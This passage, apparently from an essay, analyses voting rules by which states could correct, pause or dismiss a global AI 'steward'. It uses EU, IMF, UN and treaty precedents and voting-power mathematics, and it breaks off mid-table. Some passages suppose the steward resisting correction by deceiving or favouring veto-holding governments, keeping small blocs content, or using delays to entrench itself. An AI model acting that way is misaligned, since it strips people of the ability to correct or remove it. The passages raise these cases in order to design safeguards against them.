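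The case for giving contributors more votes is partly practical. A steward might need money, chips and electricity that some states could refuse to supply, and a state that expects to be outvoted might build a rival steward instead. Extra votes are one way to keep such a state in. They can also encourage giving, as the World Bank intends when it rewards gifts to IDA. The IMF (2026) holds that voice entails "both rights and responsibilities", a phrase that also appears in the Bank's principles. Yet when some members proposed counting voluntary contributions in the IMF's formula, others strongly opposed the idea. Their resistance is understandable, since a rich government could then buy more votes whenever it wanted them.

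The main argument against weighting votes this way is that the IMF lends to countries, whereas a steward would govern them. A country can refuse an IMF loan, at least in principle, and the conditions end once it has repaid. No country could opt out of a steward with worldwide authority. States have mostly given up the idea that paying more tax entitles a person to more say over a common government. From 1849 until 1918, Prussia sorted its voters into three classes by the tax they paid, and each class chose a third of the electors. Few people would defend that system now, and votes by economic weight would apply something like it to whole countries. A poor state could pay a larger share of its income than a rich one and still get far fewer votes.

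Votes based on economic size would also let the steward influence who controls it. Suppose a state has 10% of world GDP, and the steward's policies triple its economy while the others stay the same size. The state would then have 25% of world GDP. If votes depended on GDP alone, it could block any correction that needed more than 75% of the votes, and it would have good reason to. A fault that happened to favour some countries would have the same effect, even if the steward did not intend it. IMF loans also change economies, but not on this scale. Using GDP figures from before the steward's appointment would avoid the problem but leave the weights out of date.

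Colodenco and colleagues suggest that the IMF consider separating votes on governance from the other uses of quotas, such as access to loans. A steward's treaty could similarly let contributors control how their money is spent, while basing votes to correct, pause or dismiss the steward on population, statehood or a mixture of the two. If large economies refused to join under those rules, the drafter could add a modest economic term, as Schwartzberg did for the General Assembly. It would be better to defend that term openly as a concession to get them to join than as a measure of what they deserve.

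## Double majorities: the EU Council and similar rules

A drafter can count both states and people and require a majority of each. The best-known rule of this kind is in the Council of the European Union, which uses it for about 80% of its legislative work, according to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*

### The rule as it stands

A decision passes if at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, vote for it and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. States that want to block a decision on the population test must number at least four and contain more than 35% of the population. Without the four-state minimum, Germany, France and Italy, which have 47% of the population, could block any decision by themselves.

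Most proposals come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose job is to act in the interest of the whole union. When a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy, the state test rises to 72%, or 20 states, while the population test stays at 65%. Article 238 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) sets this rule. When only some members take part in a policy, the article applies the percentages to those members and their people.

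Suppose the Commission proposes a law that the five largest states support and the other 22 oppose. The table uses the 2026 populations published by the Council of the European Union.

| States voting yes | Number | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland | 5 | 66.0% | Fails the state test |
| The other 22 | 22 | 34.0% | Fails the population test |
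| The other 22, with Spain and Poland | 24 | 53.2% | Passes, because only three states remain to block it |

The five large states clear the population test by about 4.4 million people but fall ten short on the number of states. If the other 22 states support a law that the five oppose, they meet even the 72% test for states but lose on population. As the last row shows, the law passes once any two of the large states join the 22, whatever the population on each side, because only three states then remain opposed and blocking a law takes at least four.

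The 13 smallest members, with under 10% of the population, can also block a decision, since only 14 states would remain in favour. Germany, France, Bulgaria and Malta can block one too, because together they hold 35.2% of the population.

### The weights of 1957 and the French boycott

The six founding governments negotiated the Council's first weights without a formula. The small states got the most votes per person. In return, the three large states got a threshold they could reach together, which let them outvote the small states on any Commission proposal. France got as many votes as West Germany, which had more people, and later French governments defended that parity for decades.

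When a proposal did not come from the Commission, the votes in favour had to come from at least four states, an early form of today's 72% rule. This requirement gave Luxembourg, which had no swings under the ordinary rule, one swing. It could complete a majority when the three large states were in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands were against.

The treaty extended majority voting to more subjects from January 1966. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, did not want France outvoted on them, and he also opposed a Commission plan to give the Community its own revenue. In mid-1965 France stopped attending the Council. It returned about seven months later, after a deal reached in Luxembourg in January 1966. Under this agreement, the governments would try to find a solution all could accept when a decision affected a member's very important interests. France added that discussion should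 then continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement.

This Luxembourg Compromise had no legal force and did not change the voting rules, but for most of the next twenty years governments seldom outvoted one another. France had returned in exchange for something close to a veto, which any other government that feared losing a vote could also use. The Commission lost the most, because a single unhappy government could hold up its proposals.

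### Enlargement and the Treaty of Nice

The governments renegotiated the weights each time countries joined. The table gives some members' shares of the weighted votes and, in the last column, their shares of population under today's rule. The pass marks for 1958 to 2007 come from Ehin (2025), *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*.

| Member | 1958 | 1995 | 2007 (Nice weights) | 2026 (population) |
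|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 23.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| France | 23.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Spain | not a member | 9.2% | 7.8% | 10.9% |
| Poland | not a member | not a member | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Netherlands | 11.8% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Belgium | 11.8% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Pass mark | 70.6% | 71.3% | 73.9% | 65%, plus 15 states |

The large states complained that their voting shares kept falling. Axel Moberg, a civil servant who took part in some of the negotiations, points out in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Is the Double Majority Really Double?* that this happens in any club that admits new members, and that the small states' shares had fallen too. But most of the countries waiting to join were small, and the large states wanted more votes before admitting them.

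The leaders met at Nice in December 2000 to settle the matter, and according to CVCE's *The Nice European Council*, it was the longest such meeting ever held. The Commission had proposed a simple double majority, which required more than half the states with more than half the people, and the smaller states supported it. The governments chose new weights instead. Germany, France, Britain and Italy each went from 10 votes to 29, and Spain went from 8 to 27. The governments also set aside 27 votes for Poland. According to Fox News' *Key Points of the Treaty of Nice*, the Netherlands went from 5 to 13 and Belgium from 5 to 12.

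Much of the bargaining was about rank. Germany had 82 million people after reunification and France about 60 million. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder suggested that one extra vote would be enough, but President Jacques Chirac would not give up parity, according to a newspaper report in European Sources Online. In compensation, Germany got a rule that let any member demand a check that the states in favour contained at least 62% of the population. Once the union had 27 members, any three of the four largest states together held 87 votes, four short of the 91 needed to block. Three that included Germany could still block through the population check, because they had more than 38% of the people. Germany also kept all its seats in the European Parliament, while most members lost some.

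The five largest states gave up their second seats on the Commission in exchange for the new weights. Smaller states won a rule that a majority of members must always be in favour. Belgium lost its equal vote with the Netherlands, and the leaders agreed to hold future summits in Brussels, which many saw as a consolation. Spain gained the most, and Poland, which had not yet joined, gained just as much.

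The resulting rule had three tests, and few people liked it. When a journalist asked Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, whether the weights were easy to explain, he replied, according to Agence Europe, "no, its complicated, for this reason we have proposed double majority".

### How the double majority won

In 2002 the EU set up a Convention, chaired by the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, to draft a constitution. The Convention proposed to drop the weights and require the support of half the states, representing 60% of the population. Germany stood to gain most, since its population would count in full for the first time. Spain and Poland refused to give up the weights they had just negotiated, so the summit of December 2003 ended without agreement.

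The governments reached agreement in June 2004, after Spain elected a government more willing to compromise. They raised the state threshold to 55% for the small states, and the population threshold to 65%, which made it easier for Spain and Poland to join a blocking minority. The four-state condition reassured the other governments that three large states could not block alone. Smaller governments had favoured a double majority at Nice, but with a 65% population threshold it mostly helped the largest states, so a government's view of a double majority may depend almost entirely on the two percentages.

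The Treaty of Lisbon replaced the rejected constitution and kept its voting rule, but added the delay that Poland had won. The new rule began in 2014, but any member could insist on the Nice weights, so the shift in power would not take effect before April 2017 (Piedrafita 2014). Poland also got a stronger version of an older promise that the Council would keep looking for a compromise if a measure's opponents came close to being able to block it. Ehin reports that the new rule benefited Germany, France, Britain and Italy and reduced the influence of medium-sized and smaller states.

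The double majority has the practical advantage of adjusting automatically when a country joins or grows, whereas every enlargement had reopened the haggling over weights. A treaty on a steward would benefit from this too, since nobody should want to renegotiate the power to correct the steward every few years while it is running.

### Does the state test do anything?

Moberg thinks the double majority would work almost like a single population test. Governments in these negotiations cared mostly about being able to block proposals, and in his view they would nearly always do so through the population test. A coalition of states with 65% of the people would almost always include enough states to pass the state test, which would therefore "hardly ever play a role".

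Counting every possible coalition equally gives a different result. On the 2026 figures, about 18% of coalitions pass the population test and 35% pass the state test. According to Petróczy and Csató, 13.2% win, so the state test removes more than a quarter of the coalitions that have enough people. But Moberg's claim is about the coalitions that actually form. The state test decides the result only when most large states are on one side and most small states are on the other, which rarely happens in the EU. Disputes over farm spending, migration or the budget have large and small states on both sides. A steward that treated large and small states differently could easily divide them by size, and the state test would then matter a great deal.

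Moberg also objects to reading a figure like 13.2% as the chance that the Council reaches a decision. The figure treats each government's vote as a single coin toss, but governments negotiate. If enough of them object, the others offer changes until the blocking minority breaks up, and hardly any proposal under majority voting has stayed blocked for good. This is a sound objection to using the figure as a forecast, but the figure is still a fair way to compare two rules, because fewer winning coalitions mean that each member of a possible majority can demand more for its support.

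### Changing the thresholds without changing the shares

Petróczy and Csató computed every member's exact Shapley-Shubik index for population tests from 51% to 80% combined with state tests from 11 to 20 states. They left out the four-state condition because it changes the result for only 21 of the 134 million coalitions. The table gives some of their results. The last column shows how much of its present power the worst-affected state would lose.

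| Population test | States needed | Coalitions that win | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (today) | 15 | 13.2% | none |
| 64% | 15 | 14.2% | Poland, 2.5% |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | Spain, 2.0% |
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | Germany, 3.2% |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% | Austria, 3.2% |

Lowering both thresholds together more than doubles the share of winning coalitions but hardly changes how power is divided within the Council. Lowering the population threshold takes power from the large states, and lowering the state threshold takes it from the small ones, so the two changes nearly cancel out. In 2023 a Franco-German group of experts proposed setting both thresholds at 60%, so a winning coalition would need at least 17 states. That would strongly favour the small states and cut the share of winning coalitions to 8.4%.

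This finding about double majorities is the most useful one for drafting a correction vote, because negotiators could first settle how to share power between large and small states, then set easier thresholds for a pause and harder ones for a dismissal without reopening the first question. Since the EU's populations differ from the world's, the drafter would have to calculate the matching pairs of thresholds.

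Changing the rule might be politically harder than the table suggests. Petróczy and Csató found that any rule with more winning coalitions than today's reduces the power of either most states or states with most of the population. In the best cases the losses are tiny, but governments have fought over smaller ones, as the argument about one German vote showed.

Some pairs of thresholds defeat the purpose of having two tests. If the population threshold is high and only 11 or 12 of the 27 states are needed, power becomes more unequal than population, because almost any coalition with enough people also has enough states, and the largest members are hard to replace. A low population threshold with a high state threshold comes close to one vote per state. Even today's rule leans towards small states. Twenty of the 27 have a larger share of power than of population, but only a quarter of the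 EU's people live in them. Malta has 0.12% of the people and 0.83% of the power, whereas Poland has 8.4% and 6.8%. *The Double Majority Voting Rule of the EU* finds that the rule does not give every citizen equal power under any enlargement it tests, while square-root weights come very close to doing so.

### What new members do to old ones

The EU may admit six Western Balkan countries and later Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. Kovács and colleagues calculated how this would affect each member's power if the Council's voting rule stayed the same.

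With the six Balkan countries, the Council would have 33 members. The largest states would lose power, but the smallest existing members would gain some. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso described this effect in 1976 as the paradox of new members. It would happen here because the six countries would add under 4% to the population but raise the number of states needed from 15 to 19. A majority would need more small states, so each small state would more often be the one that completes it. Malta's normalised Banzhaf index is now 1.74%. Montenegro, which is about the same size, would enter the larger Council with 1.80%.

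Rounding explains part of the gain. In a Council of 33, 55% of the members is 18.15, which rounds up to 19, so the real threshold is 57.6%. With 36 members it is 19.8, which rounds up to 20, or 55.6%. Adding Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia would therefore raise the number of states required by only one, while the population would be 14.5% larger than now. In that case every current member would lose power, and Ukraine would rank fifth, ahead of Poland.

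Ehin asked the simpler question of which named groups of states could pass or block a decision, without using power indices. Germany, France and Italy now need 12 partners to pass a decision and would need 17 in a Council of 36, but they could still block with one partner of any size. The 13 countries that joined between 2004 and 2013 have just enough members to block today. They would lose that ability in every enlargement scenario, while the formerly communist countries would gain it. States with fewer than 10 million people would grow from 15 of 27 members to 23 of 36, with less than 17% of the population.

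Ehin concludes that a Council of 36 would give small states more weight as a group, whereas Kovács and colleagues find that each existing small state would have less power. Both are right, because the group would have more influence but would share it among more members. Concerned by such figures, the European Parliament asked governments in *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (2025) to redefine the majority to improve the balance between large and small countries, and to keep higher thresholds for the most sensitive decisions. Any such change needs every member's consent.

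A body that includes nearly every state has few new members to admit, but a member splitting in two would have the same effect as admitting the Balkan countries, because it would add a state without adding people.

### Other bodies that count twice

The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, took its present form in 1994. Developing countries wanted equal votes, as in the United Nations, and donors wanted weighted votes, as in the World Bank. They agreed that if the Facility's council could not reach consensus, a decision would need the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that together had given 60% of the contributions. Contributions count cumulatively, so a donor that stopped paying would keep much of its weight for years. If a treaty for an AI steward borrowed this rule, its drafters would have to decide whether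 a state that helped build the steward should keep its voting weight after withdrawing its support.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, comes closer to a correction vote because its members can tighten existing limits on chemicals by a vote that binds even those who voted against. At first this took two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. Rich countries did most of the consuming, so they could always block. In 1990, when the parties wanted China, India and other developing countries to join, they kept the two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of the developing and the developed countries. They also set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs, run by seven developing and seven developed countries under the same voting rule. A motion backed by all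 seven of one group and three of the other has more than two-thirds of the votes but fails because three is not a majority of seven. In practice the parties have changed the limits by consensus.

Requiring a majority from each group of countries is easy to understand and needs no data, but somebody has to sort the countries into groups, and the groups become outdated. The Montreal Protocol, for example, still classes China as a developing country.

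The International Seabed Authority divides its 36-member council more finely, into four chambers. The large consumers of minerals, the main investors in seabed mining and the main exporters of the minerals each have a four-member chamber, and the developing states on the council form the fourth chamber. A majority of any chamber can block a substantive decision, so three states can do so in any of the four-member chambers.

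This system was an attempt to bring in the United States. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, partly because the United States could be outvoted on seabed mining and had no guaranteed seat. A second agreement, in 1994, added the chambers and reserved a seat among the consumers for the country that then had the largest economy, if it wanted one. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined over the next few years. President Bill Clinton signed the agreement, but the US Senate has never voted on the Convention, and in 2025 the American government began considering applications to mine the international seabed under its own law. A voting formula can remove a government's stated objection, but the treaty may still fall short of the two-thirds Senate vote it needs. If the United States stayed out of a treaty creating a steward, it could build a steward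 of its own.

### Two tests in a correction vote

If the EU's percentages applied to the 193 members of the UN, a correction would need the support of 107 states with 65% of the world's people. The 129 smallest states, enough for a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly, would fall far short on population. The 16 largest would meet the population threshold but be 91 states short. Neither group could change the steward's instructions alone.

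The drawback of a double majority is that either many small states or a few populous ones could block a correction. Eighty-seven small states could do so although they hold less than 3.4% of humanity. India and China together have almost exactly the 35% of world population needed to block, so they could do it with two partners of moderate size. Under the ordinary default, where the steward's mandate continues unless members act, a steward trying to stay in office, or a state that profited from it, would need to keep only one such group content, and it would take little to satisfy 87 very small countries. If the mandate lapsed unless members renewed it, the same 87 could end it by themselves.

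The EU can tolerate blocking minorities because governments have time to bargain for months while the old law stays in force, which usually does little harm. Months of bargaining would be dangerous if the steward were malfunctioning. A treaty could therefore let either 107 states or states with 65% of the people pause the steward for a few weeks, but require both thresholds to dismiss it or give it new instructions. Some pauses would be unwise, but a pause that expires is a much smaller mistake than failing to stop a steward that is doing damage.

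The EU's distinction between Commission proposals and others would also carry over well. An independent inspectorate could propose corrections that would pass on the lower state test, while a motion from a group of governments would need 72% of states. This would favour corrections based on evidence over those based on grievance. The treaty would have to keep the steward out of the inspectorate's appointments and budget, and the steward's own proposals should never qualify for the lower test.

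## Setting the pass mark and deciding who can block

Negotiators tend to argue longest over the weights, but the pass mark can change a member's power just as much. The IMF illustrates this because it uses several pass marks with one set of weights.

### How an 85% rule gives one member a veto

The United States holds 16.49% of the IMF's votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Most day-to-day decisions need half of the votes, but major ones need 85%. The other 190 members together hold 83.51%, so they cannot make a major decision without the United States. No other member can block one alone, although Japan, Germany and France could together.

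The table shows roughly how American power to block and to initiate decisions changes with the pass mark under the current allocation of votes, assuming that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others.

| Pass mark | Coalitions that win | US power to prevent | US power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 20% | 98% | 25% |
| 70% | 2.4% | almost 100% | 2.5% |
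| 85% | under 0.01% | 100% | under 0.01% |

With a 60% pass mark, the United States can already block proposals almost as well as if it had a formal veto. At 85% it can block any proposal but can get almost none passed, because it has to persuade nearly every other member. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting*, found that a higher pass mark reduced the overall power of all five of the largest members, including the United States. Raising the pass mark from 70% to 85% seems to add no blocking power, but only because the calculation treats votes as coin tosses, which hardly ever produce agreement among nearly all the other members. If a steward were plainly failing, nearly all the other members could vote to correct it and the United States could still block them.

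During the talks that created the IMF, the Americans, who were to have 33% of the votes, wanted major decisions to need an 80% majority. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities for everything, with formal votes as a last resort. He warned that an 80% rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. The gold-producing countries, for example, might be able to prevent the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. The Americans insisted on the supermajority because they did not trust the new institutions.

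A member can block a decision without opposing it, as a recent IMF case shows. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, to take effect once members with 85% of all quotas had consented. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not, and without its 17.42% the total could reach only 82.58%. Both the Biden and the Trump administrations had asked Congress to authorise the increase, but Congress had not passed the law. In April 2026 the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, still hoped for approval that year, as Lawder and Shalal reported.

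The IMF also listed Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela as unable to consent for the time being. If the pass mark is a share of the whole membership, a stalled legislature or a missing government counts as a refusal. Counting only the votes cast and requiring a minimum turnout would be safer for a correction vote.

### How quickly the power to act falls

Coleman's power to act is the share of all possible coalitions that win. With a simple majority and an odd number of equal members, it is always one half. With any higher pass mark, it falls as members join, even if the pass mark stays the same.

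| Members, one vote each | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 15 | 50% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 27 | 50% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 193 | 50% | under 0.0002% | practically none |

The fall is steep because when many members vote by coin toss, the result is seldom far from an even split. A two-thirds majority is one and a half votes above the average result in a body of 9 members, and more than thirty above it in a body of 193.

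Coleman judged that the UN Security Council was "nearly immobilized originally" and that enlarging it further reduced its power to act. The Council began with 11 members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of its 2,048 possible coalitions (2.8%) could win. It now has 15 members and needs nine votes, and 2.6% of coalitions can win. Without the vetoes, the figure would be 30%. These calculations treat an abstention as a vote against, which somewhat understates the Council's power to act.

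Governments do not vote at random, and a large body can easily reach two-thirds when the same evidence persuades most of its members. A high pass mark does the most harm when the evidence is mixed, as it might be early in a steward's slow decline.

Coleman also noticed that rules often make it easier to cause a nuisance than to stop one. Any farmer beside a stream can pollute it without asking the others, but stopping the pollution usually takes a majority. False fire alarms are hard to restrain because one person can raise the alarm alone. Similarly, a steward could act without a vote, but correcting it would require one.

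### Rae's argument for a simple majority

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considers a committee member who must choose a voting rule before knowing what proposals will come up. The member is disappointed when the committee rejects a proposal they want or passes one they oppose. If each member votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, a simple majority makes disappointment least likely. Other rules sometimes let a minority overrule the majority, by blocking a proposal if the rule is stricter or passing one if it is looser. In a committee of five, a member gets the result they want 69% of the time if a proposal needs three votes to pass, 62.5% if it needs four, and 53% if it needs all five. Taylor (1969) proved the general result in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

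Rae's argument treats an unwanted change and an unwanted lack of change as equally bad, though Rae notes that a conservative would probably mind the change more. For a steward, one could be far worse than the other.

Urgency may also justify a lower pass mark. Rae cites Rousseau's advice that the faster a body must decide, the smaller the margin it should require. Some bodies even go below half, such as the US Supreme Court, which agrees to hear a case if four of its nine justices want to. Leech calls insisting on more than half "little more than a bad habit", but Rae points out that under a lower pass mark two opposed minorities could both win. The Supreme Court avoids this problem because hearing one case does not prevent it from hearing another. A rule that let a third of states pause a steward would need a safeguard, because another third might vote the next day to end the pause. The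 treaty could let a third of the votes start a short pause and require a majority to end it early.

### Weighing a wrongful correction against a missed one

The pass mark can take into account the harm done by each of the two mistakes. Suppose that n states all want to correct the steward if it is failing and otherwise leave it alone. They differ only in how they read the evidence. Each judges correctly with probability p, which is above one half, independently of the others. Before the vote, the probability that the steward needs correcting is π. A wrongful correction does harm Cw, and a missed one does harm Cm.

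Suppose k states vote yes. If the steward does need correcting, those k states are right and the other n − k are wrong, and the chance of that pattern of votes is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the steward does not need correcting, the chance of the same pattern is (1 − p)ᵏpⁿ⁻ᵏ. Correcting it has the lower expected cost when

π × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Cm > (1 − π) × (1 − p)ᵏpⁿ⁻ᵏ × Cw

Dividing one side by the other and taking logarithms gives the rule

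2k − n > ln[(1 − π)Cw / (πCm)] / ln[p / (1 − p)]

The left side is the margin of yes votes over no votes. On the right, the numerator is the case against correction before anyone votes, and the denominator is the strength of the evidence in a single vote. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved a version that also covers voters of unequal skill.

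Suppose there are 15 states, each right 70% of the time, and a 10% chance before the vote that the steward needs correcting. If both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is ln 9 / ln(7/3), or about 2.6. Yes votes must therefore outnumber no votes by at least three, which makes the pass mark 9 votes. The table gives other cases with the same 10% chance.

| States | Accuracy | Votes needed if both mistakes cost the same | If a missed correction is 20 times worse | If a wrongful correction is 20 times worse |
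|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 70% | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| 15 | 55% | 13 | 6 | no vote is enough |
| 193 | 70% | 98 | 97 | 100 |
| 193 | 55% | 102 | 95 | 110 |

When states judge fairly well, the costs hardly affect the pass mark. If one state that is right 70% of the time changes its vote from no to yes, the odds that the steward needs correcting rise more than fivefold, so two such changes outweigh a cost 20 times as high. Costs matter more if states judge poorly. In one case in the table, even a unanimous vote would not justify the correction, and Nitzan and Paroush conclude that consulting the voters is pointless in such cases.

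The same formula makes a two-thirds rule for the whole UN membership hard to defend. Even if states were right just 55% of the time, a pass mark of 129 out of 193 would be justified only if a wrongful correction were tens of thousands of times worse than a missed one.

Barberà and Jackson's theory also bases the best pass mark on how much worse one mistake is than the other, but it gives a very different answer. If one mistake is 20 times as bad, the pass mark is about 5% or 95% of the votes, depending on which mistake is worse. In their theory, votes express conflicting interests, so a small group that would suffer greatly can outweigh a large one that would suffer a little. In Nitzan and Paroush's, votes are evidence about a question on which everyone wants the right answer. A vote on whether the steward has malfunctioned is closer to Nitzan and Paroush's case, while a vote on how it should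 share out its benefits is closer to Barberà and Jackson's. This is another reason to set separate pass marks for dismissing the steward and for giving it new instructions.

### When states rely on the same information

The formula fails if the states do not judge independently. Suppose the 15 states rely on three inspection agencies, with five states following each agency, and each agency is right 70% of the time. Ten states vote to correct the steward and five vote against, which clears the pass mark of nine. If the states had judged independently, the chance that the steward needed correcting would be 88%. But only two of the three agencies have found a fault, so the chance is about 21%. It would also be about 21% if all 15 states had relied on a single agency and voted unanimously for correction.

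For such cases, Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest treating each group of linked voters as one voter and applying the formula to the groups. Here there would be three voters, and if both mistakes are equally bad, all three agencies would have to agree. Shapley and Grofman also describe a case in which exactly one of three voters is certain to be wrong but nobody knows which, so a unanimous vote would have to be mistaken.

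Raising the pass mark cannot correct for errors in shared information, since 193 governments that have read the same flawed report may all vote the same way. Separate inspection agencies with their own access to the steward would help far more. The worst case would be governments knowing only what the steward told them, because their votes would then add nothing to its account of its own conduct.

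Nitzan and Paroush's theorem also gives the best weights when states differ in accuracy. Each state's weight should be proportional to ln[p / (1 − p)], the logarithm of its odds of being right. A state that is right 90% of the time would get 5.4 times the votes of one that is right 60% of the time, and a state no better than a coin toss would get none. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five voters, two with 90% accuracy and three with 60%. The best voter alone is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time. Giving the two better voters three votes each and the others one each raises the group's accuracy to 92.7%.

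Weighting votes by quality of judgement is a poor basis for a treaty, because no record exists of who judges stewards well, and no government would sign a document that ranked its judgement below a rival's. But the theorem can still be used to test other weights. Extra votes for rich states would improve decisions only if those states judged better, for instance because they had better laboratories, and economic size is weak evidence of better judgement.

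### Reversing the default

The pass mark has the opposite effect if the steward's mandate expires unless members vote to renew it. A group that could have blocked a dismissal can instead end the mandate by blocking its renewal.

This change does not affect the power indices. Leech shows that a member's raw Banzhaf index equals twice its power to prevent action multiplied by the body's power to act. In the 1958 Council, Germany had a power to prevent action of 10/14 and the Council had a power to act of 14/64, which gives Germany an index of 5/16. If that Council had overseen a steward, Germany could have blocked 71% of the coalitions able to dismiss it under a rule that the steward continues by default, or 71% of those able to renew it under a rule that the mandate lapses by default. Germany's index would be 5/16 in both cases, but if every member voted by coin toss, the probability of the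 mandate ending would be 14/64 under the first rule and 50/64 under the second.

If renewing the steward's mandate takes 85% of the votes, any group with more than 15% can dismiss the steward by withholding its votes. With the IMF's weights, the United States could do so alone. Among 15 states with one vote each, keeping the 9-vote pass mark for correction would require letting 7 votes renew the mandate, so that 9 states must withhold their votes to end it. A two-thirds threshold for renewal, even if chosen out of caution, would let 6 states end it.

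A lapse rule still differs from a low pass mark for dismissal, because members can end the mandate only on fixed dates and a state that does not vote counts against the steward. Deadlines also tend to move. The IMF's executive board could extend the deadline for consent to the IMF's quota increase by a simple majority of the votes cast. It did so repeatedly, and in May 2026 it moved the date to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). A similar clause for a steward would stop a large state from using the deadline to extract concessions, but it could also keep an unpopular steward in office indefinitely through repeated six-month extensions. The treaty should therefore limit the number of extensions.

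### The Baruch Plan

States have argued before about whether to allow vetoes over control of a technology that could destroy them. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

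Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a violator only if all five permanent members agreed. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy alone. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said, in the speech reprinted as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His main reason was speed, as he estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

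The commission adopted a report based on the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, accepted that inspectors could make their own decisions by majority. He objected only to losing the veto over punishment, which he said violated the Charter (Kihss, 1946). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

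The veto was only part of the reason the Baruch Plan failed. The two governments also disagreed about what should happen first. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans wanted international control in place before they gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. Gromyko's counter-proposal in June would have prohibited atomic weapons and destroyed existing stocks. Only the United States had the bomb, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Keeping the veto might therefore not have saved the plan.

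The Baruch Plan is still a useful guide to what a great power might refuse. The Soviet Union objected to majority votes on punishing states, since it might be the one punished, but not to majority votes on running the system. A vote to pause a steward is like a vote on running the system, unless the steward is protecting one of the voters. A vote to give the steward new instructions could target a particular country, as a punishment does.

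### The case for and against vetoes

The strongest reason to allow vetoes is that great powers may not join without them. *The Security Council* reports that in 1945 the great powers made clear that the Council could not exist unless they had a veto, and claimed that their victory entitled them to it. A state that stayed out could build a rival steward, and a correction vote would have no authority over that steward.

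A veto may also prevent a vote from causing a war. If a majority passes a correction that a nuclear power is determined to resist, the other members must either back down or try to impose it. Forethought lists high compliance as a strength of unanimity and low compliance as a weakness of weighted voting. A veto would also protect its holder from a majority that wanted to turn the steward against it.

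The main argument against vetoes is that the steward could block a correction by keeping just one holder on its side. It could favour the holder, deceive its government, or make its economy dependent on the steward. Suppose five veto holders each have a 10% chance of falling under the steward's influence. The chance that at least one of them does is 41%. If blocking a correction took two holders, the chance that the steward influenced enough of them would drop to 8%, and if it took three, to less than 1%. These figures assume that the risks are independent, but a steward that could influence one government could probably influence others, so the real improvement would be smaller.

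A veto holder could also act out of self-interest, demanding concessions in return for its vote even when it knew the steward was failing. The veto would be very hard to remove later if its holders could also veto amendments, as they can under the UN Charter.

The history supports the claim that great powers demand vetoes, but mostly over decisions that could be used against them. It offers less evidence on whether they would demand one over switching off a system that could endanger them all. A drafter could therefore offer each great power a veto over new instructions but none over a pause. The treaty could let great powers block a dismissal only if at least two or three objected together, much as the EU requires four states to block on population. If a great power still refused to join, the treaty could give it a veto on dismissal that expired after a month, with the steward paused throughout.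 This would give that power time to negotiate without letting the steward use the delay to secure its position.

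## The same correction vote under five formulas

Suppose the world had only five states and they were voting on whether to dismiss the steward. Five states can form 32 coalitions, few enough to check every formula by hand. The figures are made up.

| | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of world economy | 15% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 15% |

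V is populous and poor, and Y has few people but the largest economy.

### Counting the winning coalitions

Equal votes, votes by population and votes by economic share all require two-thirds of the votes to dismiss the steward. The square-root rule uses the Jagiellonian pass mark. The double majority copies the EU's percentages, so it requires three members (55% of five, rounded up) with at least 65% of the population. It also prevents any member from blocking alone, so any four members can dismiss the steward whatever their population.

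The fourth column lists the smallest winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves. Adding members to them gives all the others.

| Formula | Votes of V, W, X, Y, Z | Needed | Smallest winning coalitions | Winning coalitions out of 32 |
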